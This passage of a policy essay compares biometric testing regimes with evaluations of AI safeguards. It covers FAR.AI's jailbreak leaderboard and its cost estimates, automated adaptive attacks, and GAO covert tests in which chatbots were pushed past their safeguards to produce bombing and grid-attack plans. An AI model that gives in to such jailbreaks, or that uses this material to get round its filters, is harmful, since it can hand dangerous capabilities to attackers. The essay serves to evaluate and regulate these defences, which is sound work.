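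The most serious gap is attacks outside the test's scope. A presentation attack happens in front of the camera, but some attackers now bypass the camera altogether. A product can hold a valid certificate for resisting masks and still be open to these attacks, which Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved* describes as the industry's principal fear in 2026. Under the FIDO rules for remote identity checks, vendors only have to document their protection against such attacks. The Kantara Initiative, however, has added certification criteria for them, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

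### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparable test of AI systems, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. They used each company's ordinary API, so the attacks had to get past both the model's training and any filters around it.

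The researchers built attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. These components could form more than 100 million combinations. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 without tailoring them to any particular model or domain.

The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests in each domain sought specific technical details, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical and more obviously harmful.

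Trying every attack on every request would have required too many resources, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half, and tested those that passed on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

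| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's attacks were far more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. A test that used only random attacks would have badly underestimated what a skilled person could do.

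Results also differed between biology and chemistry. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Even the expert's attacks produced none in biology for Grok 4.5, although ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. But in chemistry, the estimated cost of finding one for Grok 4.5 was only $102.

Timm and colleagues scored the models only on harmful requests. A regulator would also need to know how often Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse legitimate requests before concluding that their safeguards are better overall.

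### How the researchers checked their judge

FAR.AI used a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge whether each attack succeeded. The model scored each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how many items it contained from a checklist of harmful details. An attack counted as successful if the answer reached the cutoff on all three. The scores don't establish whether the instructions would work. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to research suggesting that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

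Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the judge by labeling 600 answers. The judge agreed with the final labels 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones, so the leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks. Two people labeling the same answers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement).

The labelers rechecked the 84 answers on which they and the judge had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and changed 18 labels. Because they did not recheck the answers on which everyone had agreed, the recheck could only raise the agreement rate, which went from 86% to 89%.

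The miss rate also depends on how the researchers chose the sample. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, they took 400 answers, about half of which the judge had flagged. The published counts imply that 97% of the flagged answers and 28% of the unflagged ones were harmful. If those shares held for every attack, an attack rejected because the judge counted it as successful on only 70% of requests would actually have succeeded on about 76%.

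For the two companies whose models resisted jailbreaking, the check was much less informative. People read 200 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are earlier models than the ones on the leaderboard, and found none that were harmful. This supports the judge's result that jailbreaks of these companies' models are rare, but the check couldn't measure how often the judge misses one, because the sample contained none. The "none found" results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be stronger if people had also read a sample of answers from those two models, especially those closest to the cutoff.

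### What a $58 jailbreak costs the next attacker

FAR.AI's cost estimate multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of attacks an attacker would have to try and the number of attempts needed to check each. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, since an attacker is less likely to stumble on one of ten versions of the same idea than on one of ten different ideas. FAR.AI assumes the attacker tests each attack on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test would pay $719 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in chemistry instead of $102. The models' ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied such assumptions, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

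Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, they calculated a lower bound on the cost of finding one. They are 95% confident that, if one exists among attacks of this kind, finding it would cost at least $14,200 in any given domain. The bound is the same for every combination of model and domain without a success, because it depends on the size of the search rather than the strength of the safeguards. By the rule of 3, no success in 1,000 random attacks means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in 1,000 work. These limits apply only to someone who draws attacks at random from the same collection, and an attacker with a better idea might spend far less.

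The $58 estimate for a jailbreak can't be compared directly with the $30 of materials for a mask. A biometric level fixes the attacker's budget and the test measures how often attacks succeed, whereas FAR.AI fixes the success rate at 75% and estimates the budget. The $58 also leaves out the work of building FAR.AI's tools, so an attacker starting from nothing would spend more.

The larger difference is that a successful jailbreak is easier to reuse than a successful mask. Someone who has made a mask of one person must make another for the next victim, and usually has to get hold of that victim's phone as well. A universal jailbreak is a piece of text that works on most requests in a domain, and anyone can copy it. If 1,000 people use the same $58 jailbreak before the company blocks it, finding it cost about six cents per user. Cost-to-break is therefore a measure of what the first attacker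 spends, and provides almost no information about later attackers.

Levels based on time and skill could still be useful for filters. A regulator could ask for separate results against a layperson with a day, a proficient attacker with a week, and a team of experts with automated tools. It should also keep access to the product as a factor, though the FIDO Alliance leaves it out. Attackers can't buy a copy of a hosted filter to study at home, and the company can watch every attempt and close their accounts. The result therefore depends on whether monitoring and account closures were active during the test.

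### Attacks that adapt to the filter

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers. It excluded adaptive attacks, which build on the results of earlier attempts, because running them against four models and hundreds of requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so they present the test as a minimum standard. The FIDO Alliance makes a similar choice by not testing level C. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that an automated adaptive attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

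Adaptation is a greater problem for filters than for fingerprint sensors because each attempt takes so little effort. If a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, an attacker has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding in five tries on a phone. Against a filter, a program can make a thousand independent tries automatically, which raises the chance to 63%. Closing suspicious accounts helps, as long as the attacker can't easily open new ones.

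A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date quickly. Biometric attacks get easier over time, and the FIDO Alliance expects to revise its levels as instructions for making fakes spread, but a person still has to make each fake. A text attack can reach thousands of people on the day someone posts it, and the developer can block its exact wording just as fast. After that, a test that includes the attack mainly measures whether the developer has seen it.

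FAR.AI adapted public attacks instead of copying them, because companies patch the well-known versions. It also gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could improve their defenses. A fair retest would therefore need newly written attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise its methods as attacks and defenses change.

### Reporting the search as well as the result

A single success rate is a poor summary when attackers can choose their methods and keep trying. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* contrasts the statistical approach of biometric testers with that of information security specialists, who ask, "did I get in or not?" For a universal jailbreak, that question is more relevant than a success rate, but a "no" is uninformative unless the tester describes how hard people tried.

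AISI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model by how much time experts spend on it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, when tested for biological misuse. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, puts the increase at "from minutes to several hours". AISI had found a vulnerability in every system it tested, so reporting only success or failure would have shown no improvement. Still, the comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and several hours is not long for someone planning a biological attack.

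Suppose an evaluator finds no universal jailbreak in a filter. A useful report could then contain the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Effort | four people who had broken other filters, 300 hours in total, $5,000 of computing |
| Access | ordinary accounts, no view of the filter's scores, account closures switched off |
| Stopping rule | stop at the first universal jailbreak or after 300 hours, as agreed in advance |
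| Bound | at 95% confidence, testers like these would need more than 100 hours on average |

The bound comes from the rule of 3, applied to hours instead of prompts. If these testers found a universal jailbreak every 100 hours on average, at a constant rate, the chance of finding none in 300 hours would be about 5%. The chance of finding none in 20 hours would be 82%, so if a developer could end the test early, the testers would probably find no universal jailbreaks even in a weak filter. The evaluator therefore has to set the stopping rule before the test begins and publish it.

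The same calculation applies to Anthropic's 2026 bounty program, which found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours. The true average could be as low as about 370 hours per vulnerability at 95% confidence. Even that figure holds only if all the red-teamers are equally skilled, and the one who succeeded needed only 30 hours. An average over attackers hides how well the most skilled one did, just as an average over masks hides how well the best mask did, so an evaluator should list the hours and results for each person or team separately.

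## Laboratory tests, staged trials and tests of live systems

A jailbreak that gets past a filter in a test may still fail against the live service, because the company may close the attacker's account first. A filter that does well in a test can also fail to protect the service if it is badly connected to the rest of the system or switched off. Biometric testers faced a similar problem with matchers that did well on stored photographs but badly at a real entrance. They now classify tests by how much of the real setting each one includes.

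*An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) described three kinds of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs software on stored samples, as NIST's face tests do. In a scenario evaluation, people try a complete system, including its sensor, in a setting that imitates a real use, such as the door of a secure room. An operational evaluation measures a particular system at the site where it is used.

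| Kind of test | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | gives every product the same samples, in very large numbers | leaves out the camera, the users and the staff |
| Scenario | includes the camera and the way people behave in front of it | is smaller, and nobody can repeat it exactly |
| Operational | includes the real site and its users | applies to one site, where testers often can't tell whom the system missed |

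The international standards keep these categories. ISO/IEC (2007) covers technology and scenario evaluations, and ISO/IEC (2012) covers operational ones, including the data a working system may keep so its owner can monitor performance. The operational standard excludes vulnerability testing, so a system can do well in an operational evaluation without facing an attacker.

The US Department of Homeland Security runs scenario evaluations in which volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint while cameras and matchers try to identify them. Unlike technology evaluations, which use stored photographs, these trials can count people the camera failed to photograph properly. Suppose 500 volunteers walk through, the camera gets no usable picture of 25, and the matcher misses 1% of the rest. A technology evaluation would give a miss rate of 1%, but the whole system failed to recognize about 30 people,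 or 6%.

### Police cameras in London and Cardiff

In an operational evaluation, such as a police scan of a crowd for wanted people, nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognized. Britain's National Physical Laboratory solved this problem by sending volunteers through the crowd. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported on five police deployments in July and August 2022. The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, according to the laboratory's later report on the same data, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

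The testers kept the volunteers off the police's own watchlists to avoid disrupting the operation. They saved the video and later replayed it through the same software the police used, NEC's NeoFace, with a test watchlist that included the volunteers. The table gives the results at the software's default threshold of 0.6, along with Mansfield's figures for earlier versions.

| Software | Images on watchlist | People on the watchlist recognized | False alerts, per person not on the watchlist |
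|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 version | 10,000 | 89% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 2022 version | 1,000 | 89% | 1 in 60,000 |
| Earlier versions | 2,000 to 4,000 | 72% | 1 in 1,000 |

When the testers searched with still photographs of the volunteers instead of video, the same software ranked the right person first among about 178,000 images every time. The crowd explains some of the difference between 100% and 89%, but not all of it, because the photograph searches also used no threshold. The software recognized only 83% of volunteers under 20. Mansfield attributes this partly to their height and to timing, because all those under 18 came on the busiest day, when taller people often hid them from the camera.

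The results for race depended on the threshold. At 0.64 or above, there were no false alerts. At 0.6, seven volunteers triggered false alerts, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.58 and below, significantly more black volunteers than white or Asian ones triggered them. In their summary, *operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the police stressed that the software has settings at which its performance does not differ significantly between groups. Big Brother Watch (2023), which campaigns against surveillance, responded that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could mitigate by changing the settings.

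Both descriptions fit the data, but seven people are too few to rule out a gap at 0.6. Black volunteers made up 28% of the group. Even if race made no difference, there would be about a 10% chance that four or more of the seven were black. Four of seven is about twice their share of the group, so a disparity that large could have gone undetected. Mansfield recommends a threshold of 0.6 or higher where police can use one.

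The laboratory's 2025 report covers different software, made by Cognitec and used by police to search the Police National Database for unknown faces. With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.9% of searches. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 91.9% of people and produced no false positives. At 0.8, it wrongly returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate was 0.4% for black men and 9.9% for black women.

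This was a technology evaluation that reused the photographs from 2022, and the small number of volunteers limits its precision. There were no false positives in 3,914 searches at the 0.9 threshold, which suggests a true rate below 0.08% if the searches were independent. But they used several pictures of each of the 401 volunteers, and if one person's pictures tend to give the same result, the limit is closer to 3 ÷ 401, or 0.7%. The 9.9% figure is based on 60 black women. Most of the pictures were also clear and well posed, unlike many that investigators get from security cameras.

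In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 data to test live recognition software called Corsight Apollo 4. This makes it easier to compare products, but it provides no new evidence about current cameras or other locations. None of the laboratory's tests of NeoFace or Cognitec's software measured what officers did with the results. The number of false matches officers reject might depend on how alert they are.

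### Laboratory rank and field performance

*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020), a protocol from a Stanford workshop, gives two reasons why vendors' accuracy figures may not hold in the field. "Domain shift" is a difference in the data. For example, a vendor may develop its software with clear, well-lit photographs, while its customer uses video from police body cameras. "Institutional shift" is a difference in how people use the results. Machine learning specialists may run the software during a test, but officers with no technical training may interpret its output later. The protocol recommends assessing the software's performance over time and making it easier for users to test it in their own setting.

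Some vendors have made a similar complaint about NIST. In 2022 the video surveillance company Oosto argued that even NIST's "wild" photographs are relatively clear, with good lighting and a camera near face level, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*. NIST's tests also did not measure whether software could pick one person out of a crowd. FaceTec objected that NIST used only two-dimensional images and so could not test its three-dimensional system, for which FaceTec claimed one false match in 125 million. The limits they describe are real, though both companies had a commercial reason to play down a ranking that didn't suit their products, and FaceTec's figure, like any vendor's, needs outside testing.

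Changing the test data can change which product looks better. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, examined NIST's results for four fingerprint programs on four databases. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, one program's miss rate ranged from 0.45% to 1.55%, depending on the database. Switching from one database to another improved that program's results but worsened a rival's. They conclude that a technology test measures how software performs on a particular database, and that averaging across databases doesn't produce a general accuracy figure.

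Field tests can't replace laboratory tests. At one false alert per 6,000 people, a tester would need about 180,000 people to walk past the camera to expect 30 errors. The National Physical Laboratory had 401 volunteers, so it searched for them in a watchlist of 178,000 images and scaled the result down to smaller watchlists. Even its field test depended on a laboratory technique to estimate the false alert rate. A laboratory test is also the only one of the three kinds of test that another tester could repeat exactly, which makes it the best way to compare two versions of a product.

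So a buyer can reasonably use laboratory results to reject weak products and then try the rest on site. A matcher that misses many people in clear photographs is unlikely to do better in a crowd. But the difference between laboratory miss rates of 0.1% and 0.2% is a poor guide to which product will work better at a particular station entrance.

### A filter alone and the service around it

Running a safeguard classifier on stored prompts is a technology evaluation. Inviting red-teamers to attack a copy of the whole service is close to a scenario evaluation, and attacking the public service through ordinary accounts is an operational one. Domain shift can make a classifier's laboratory error rates misleading, as it did for detectors whose developers set thresholds on curated prompts. A public service also has the model's own refusals, monitoring, account bans and human review, which a test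 of the classifier leaves out.

Multiplying the error rates of separate layers gives the combined error rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a model and its filter would each stop 90% of harmful requests on their own. If their failures are independent, 1% of requests get past both. If they fail on the same requests, 10% get through, and if they never fail on the same request, none do. Only testing the two together can distinguish these cases.

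*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which researchers ran jailbreaks aimed at a model's own safety training through a pipeline that filtered both prompts and answers. Nearly every technique was detectable by at least one filter, so earlier studies of models alone may have overestimated how well these jailbreaks work in practice. The researchers also found room to improve the filters' balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

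This is good evidence that a model can fail without the whole service failing, but weaker evidence that any given service is safe. A company may not run the filter that detects a particular technique, and running many filters adds false positives. Five filters that each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate prompts would together flag up to 5%. The jailbreaks were also designed to beat models rather than filters, and a determined attacker would try to beat both.

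Testing the parts separately is still useful for finding out which layer failed. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifier system.

Institutional shift, meaning differences in how people use a system's output, also matters for safeguards. A classifier may flag the right conversation but have no effect because the reviewer is busy or used to false alarms. A tester can measure this by adapting the National Physical Laboratory's method of sending known people through a crowd. With management's agreement, the tester could have test accounts hold harmful conversations without telling the reviewers, then record how many accounts the company acts on and how long that takes.

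### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two tests concerned a bombing and two concerned an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. The investigators triggered every platform's safeguards at some point, and the platforms refused requests, removed content or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

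GAO randomly assigned the platforms to the two scenarios, tested each platform once and did not disclose which one produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The published results are labeled A to D. Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, adds that GAO decided in advance to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

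One successful attempt to get past a platform's safeguards is enough to show that they could fail against ordinary users with common techniques, and GAO showed this for four major services. One test per platform can't establish how often the safeguards fail, because even safeguards that fail in only 5% of such tests could fail the one that was run. If all four platforms had the same failure rate, four failures in four tests would put that rate above about 47% with 95% confidence, but there is no good reason to assume that they do.

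The results can't be used to rank the companies either, even by someone who knows which letter stands for which company, because no platform was tested on both scenarios. They also don't refute narrower claims about particular classifiers. For example, Anthropic's 2026 red-teaming used CBRN questions, and neither of GAO's scenarios involved CBRN weapons.

A safeguard's measured failure rate depends heavily on the unit of error. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. But the investigators got what they wanted, so the safeguards failed in the only test of ChatGPT if the whole test is the unit. That measure is more relevant to a regulator concerned about attacks, since an attacker needs only a few useful answers.

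Account bans are harder to assess. Developers quoted in an earlier GAO review, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, said they monitor how people use their models after release, and one said it restricts users who break its policies. In the covert tests, Brinsa reports, one company suspended GAO's account only after testing had ended. That was too late to withhold the information, but it might still be early enough to stop a real attack if the company also alerted the police. GAO's tests did not measure this.

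A larger test could answer many of these questions with moderate effort. If five teams each tried both scenarios on all four platforms, the 40 tests would take 480 hours, at 12 hours each. The teams should also send harmless requests on the same subjects to measure false positives.

### When a result stops applying

GAO published its results about seven months after the tests. Google responded that GAO had tested earlier models, and Anthropic said it could not verify the findings (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards. They may well be right, but only new tests could confirm the improvements.

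The National Physical Laboratory names the software version tested in each of its reports, and a police force can keep using that version for years. An AI company may retrain its filter every few weeks, so a certificate can soon be out of date, a problem often called version drift. A full retest after every update would be too expensive, and requiring one in advance would leave known jailbreaks open while the developer waited. Letting the developer install urgent repairs at once, then matching the scope of the retest to the change, would be more practical.

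| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | one error rate falls and the other rises | both error rates, from saved scores if possible |
| Retrained classifier | it catches new attacks but misses old ones | all families of attack, and legitimate prompts |
| New underlying model | the model refuses less, or a probe misreads its activations | the filter and the whole service |
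| Revised policy | labels on the test items no longer match the rules | both error rates, after relabeling |
| New language, file type or tool | users send inputs unlike those in the test | both error rates on the new inputs |
| Changes to monitoring, bans or review | harmful accounts stay open longer | the live service, with test accounts |

Developers shouldn't decide alone which changes to a filter are too small to report. Wayman and colleagues describe a 1987 collection of speech recordings in which a minor equipment change about halfway through altered the sound. The change disrupted analysis for years, until researchers understood what had happened. A developer could log every change to the filter and give the evaluator access to the log.

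For routine updates, a short comparison may be enough. The evaluator runs the same 1,000 attacks through the old and new filters, preferably on a private copy. Suppose the new filter misses 28 attacks that the old one caught, and catches 12 that the old one missed. By McNemar's test, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, which would be good reason for a full retest.

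The evaluator should compare each update with the version it originally certified as well as with the previous one. If a filter starts with a miss rate of 5% and each weekly update adds half a percentage point, the miss rate would reach 15% after 20 weeks, even though no single week's change would look alarming.

A retest may also be necessary when the developer has changed nothing, for example after someone publishes a new universal jailbreak or the number of refusals changes suddenly. If a filter normally refuses 5,000 of 10 million requests a day, chance alone would typically move that number by only about 70 in either direction. A rise to 6,000 means that something has changed, though the cause may only be a disease outbreak that has led more people to ask about viruses. The evaluator can find out by reading a sample of the refused requests. Attackers also improve without publishing their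 methods, so a certificate should expire after a fixed period even if nobody has reported a problem.

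## What regulators can do with a test result

A regulator can use a test result to issue a certificate that expires, reject a product that falls below a pass mark, or provide evidence against a company that makes a false claim. It can also publish results so that buyers can compare products. Biometrics has a working example of each.

| Use of a result | Biometric example | Who decides what is good enough |
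|---|---|---|
| Published comparison | NIST's face recognition tables | each buyer |
| Pass mark | MINEX, for US federal identity cards | the government |
| Accredited certificate | FIDO certification | an industry body, relying on an approved laboratory |
| Evidence against a false claim | the IntelliVision case | the Federal Trade Commission, or a court |

### Rankings and pass marks

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation has no pass mark. NIST publishes tables of every algorithm's error rates, and a border agency and a phone maker can use the same tables to choose different products. The tables also give a vendor in tenth place a reason to improve, which a pass mark would not. But they can't stop a careless buyer from choosing a low-ranked product.

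The MINEX fingerprint tests are stricter because the government is the buyer and the products have to work together. US federal employees' identity cards hold templates of two fingerprints. One company's software may make the template and another's may compare it with a finger at a door, so a poor product can cause failures in offices that never bought it. Under the original criteria, a product could miss no more than 1% of genuine comparisons at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. It had to meet that limit with every product that had already qualified, not just on average.

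A pass mark suited this case well because the government knew how its staff would use the cards, and people's fingerprints do not change in response to a test. A pass mark for AI filters would need regular revision because jailbreaks change in response to testing.

### Certificates from accredited laboratories

A certificate states that a product met a requirement, while accreditation states that a laboratory is competent to test it. FIDO certification uses both. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and the FIDO Alliance issues the certificate if it passes. These are the current limits for biometric components, such as the fingerprint reader in a phone:

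| Grade | People tested | False positive rate | Miss rate | Fakes accepted, any one type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

Another passage in the same rules applies the 1% false positive limit to grades 1 and 1+, and the 0.01% limit to grades 2 and 2+. The table is more plausible, because its limits fit the number of people. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, and 245 people form 29,890. If those comparisons were independent and produced no errors, the rule of 3 would support limits of 1% and 0.01% respectively.

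For the two grades tested on 25 people, the vendor must also document a false positive rate of at most one in 10,000 from its own testing. A regulator that relies on a certificate should therefore check which figures the laboratory measured and which the vendor supplied.

Published certificates are brief but informative. The FIDO Alliance's listing for version 9.0.3 of iProov's face verification product names the laboratory and reports a false positive rate of 0.021%, a miss rate of 0.14%, no accepted fakes, and an expiry date in January 2028. An entry for the Finnish company Candour lists the version of each of five software components and a false positive rate of 0.00%, but not the number of people tested. The current rules require only 25 people at that level, and even zero errors in 300 independent comparisons would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1%.

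The FIDO rules also cover software that runs on a server, as AI filters usually do. The vendor packages the software in a container, a self-contained copy that can run on another machine, and only the laboratory controls it during the test. The laboratory may rent a cloud computer, but the cloud company must not have access to the software or data, and the vendor must not receive the test images. A developer could package a text-only filter in the same way, though a probe would still need the model.

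Good laboratories may be scarce. Biometric Update (2025) described BixeLab, which tests for FIDO, as one of only three laboratories in the world accredited for biometrics under NIST's program. An accreditor could assess jailbreak testers by giving each team the same filter with ten known weaknesses. If a team later reported that another filter had no weaknesses, a regulator could place some trust in that report if the team had found nine of the ten, but very little if it had found three.

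### The IntelliVision case

In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, used NIST's results to challenge a company's advertising. The company, IntelliVision, sold face recognition software that its parent company built into home security products. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had zero gender or racial bias, had been trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photograph or video.

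IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published results that were relevant to the company's claims about accuracy and bias. As of December 19, 2023, none of the company's algorithms was among the 100 with the lowest miss rates, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no testing of its own to support either claim.

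The other two allegations did not depend on NIST. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and made altered copies of those images, and that its tests were insufficient to support the claim about photographs and video. In describing the false claims, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) likewise cited NIST only on accuracy.

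IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the argument. One possible weakness is that developers may submit prototypes to NIST, and the FTC did not state in its complaint whether the tested algorithms were the ones in IntelliVision's products. Rank is also a poor measure of absolute accuracy, since 100 algorithms may differ only slightly in accuracy. But IntelliVision had compared itself with the rest of the market, so a ranking was suitable evidence.

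The FTC can challenge a claim without a ranking. In guidance published the same month, the FTC (2024) told sellers of biometric products that they need proof when they make a claim and that "testing after the fact isn't enough." The settlement also requires "competent and reliable testing" to support IntelliVision's future claims, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. If an AI developer advertised a block rate, the FTC could ask for the same kind of proof.

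In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena can cover test records that outside researchers never see, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Action against false claims works best alongside a duty to disclose. The FTC has less to challenge when a developer publishes no error rates, so enforcement alone could encourage companies to make vaguer claims.

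### What the law asks about AI safeguards

None of the main laws or commitments on frontier AI sets a maximum error rate for a safeguard classifier. They mostly require companies to have a process and describe it.

| Rule | What it asks | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | evaluate the riskiest models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks | the European Commission's AI Office | duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
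| California's frontier AI law | publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | the state attorney general | since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | similar disclosures, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | a new state office and the attorney general | from January 2027 |
| US accord of September 2026 | internal controls, an outside auditor and a review by the board | the company's auditor and board | from December 31, 2026 |

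The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an outside test of safeguards. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test whether their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find qualified evaluators. The companies report to the AI Office, so the public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that do not sign.

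The AI Act treats some biometric systems more strictly. A company that sells a system for identifying people at a distance will need an outside "notified body" to assess the system, unless the company has fully applied official European standards, in which case it may do the assessment itself. Software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as a phone lock, is exempt. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, so AI regulators cannot yet learn from how they work in practice.

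California requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to hire any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. An inflated claim about a bioweapon filter could therefore lead to a penalty, much as IntelliVision faced regulatory action over an inflated accuracy claim.

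The US accord is a set of voluntary commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump. It leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed in December to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that January date. But they set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

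The auditors might not test misuse filters. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." That concerns what a model does on its own, not whether it helps someone make a weapon. The auditors are also supposed to monitor "model safety", which could include filters, but a regulator would have to read each auditor's instructions to find out.

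Professional auditors have asked for rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. Both commentators work for firms that sell audits and could gain from stricter requirements. Even so, a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for an easy one. FIDO vendors also choose and pay their laboratories, but the laboratories must be on an accredited list and follow a published method.

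### When the method is secret too

NIST keeps its face photographs secret but publishes nearly everything else about the tests, including the software interface, the rules for entry and the formulas for the error rates. A vendor can check that NIST measured the right thing without seeing any test images. For its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, however, the US government has published neither the test material nor the method.

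According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework comes from an executive order of June 2, 2026, and covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It measures what a model can do rather than how well its filter works, so a company's participation is no evidence that its safeguards are good. It is still a relevant example of how a government might run secret tests.

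The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the order, officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and a model that reaches its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.

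The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government did so despite a September agreement between the two sides.

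The government argued that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited the privacy of internal deliberations and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. It withheld emails naming the trusted partners partly because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

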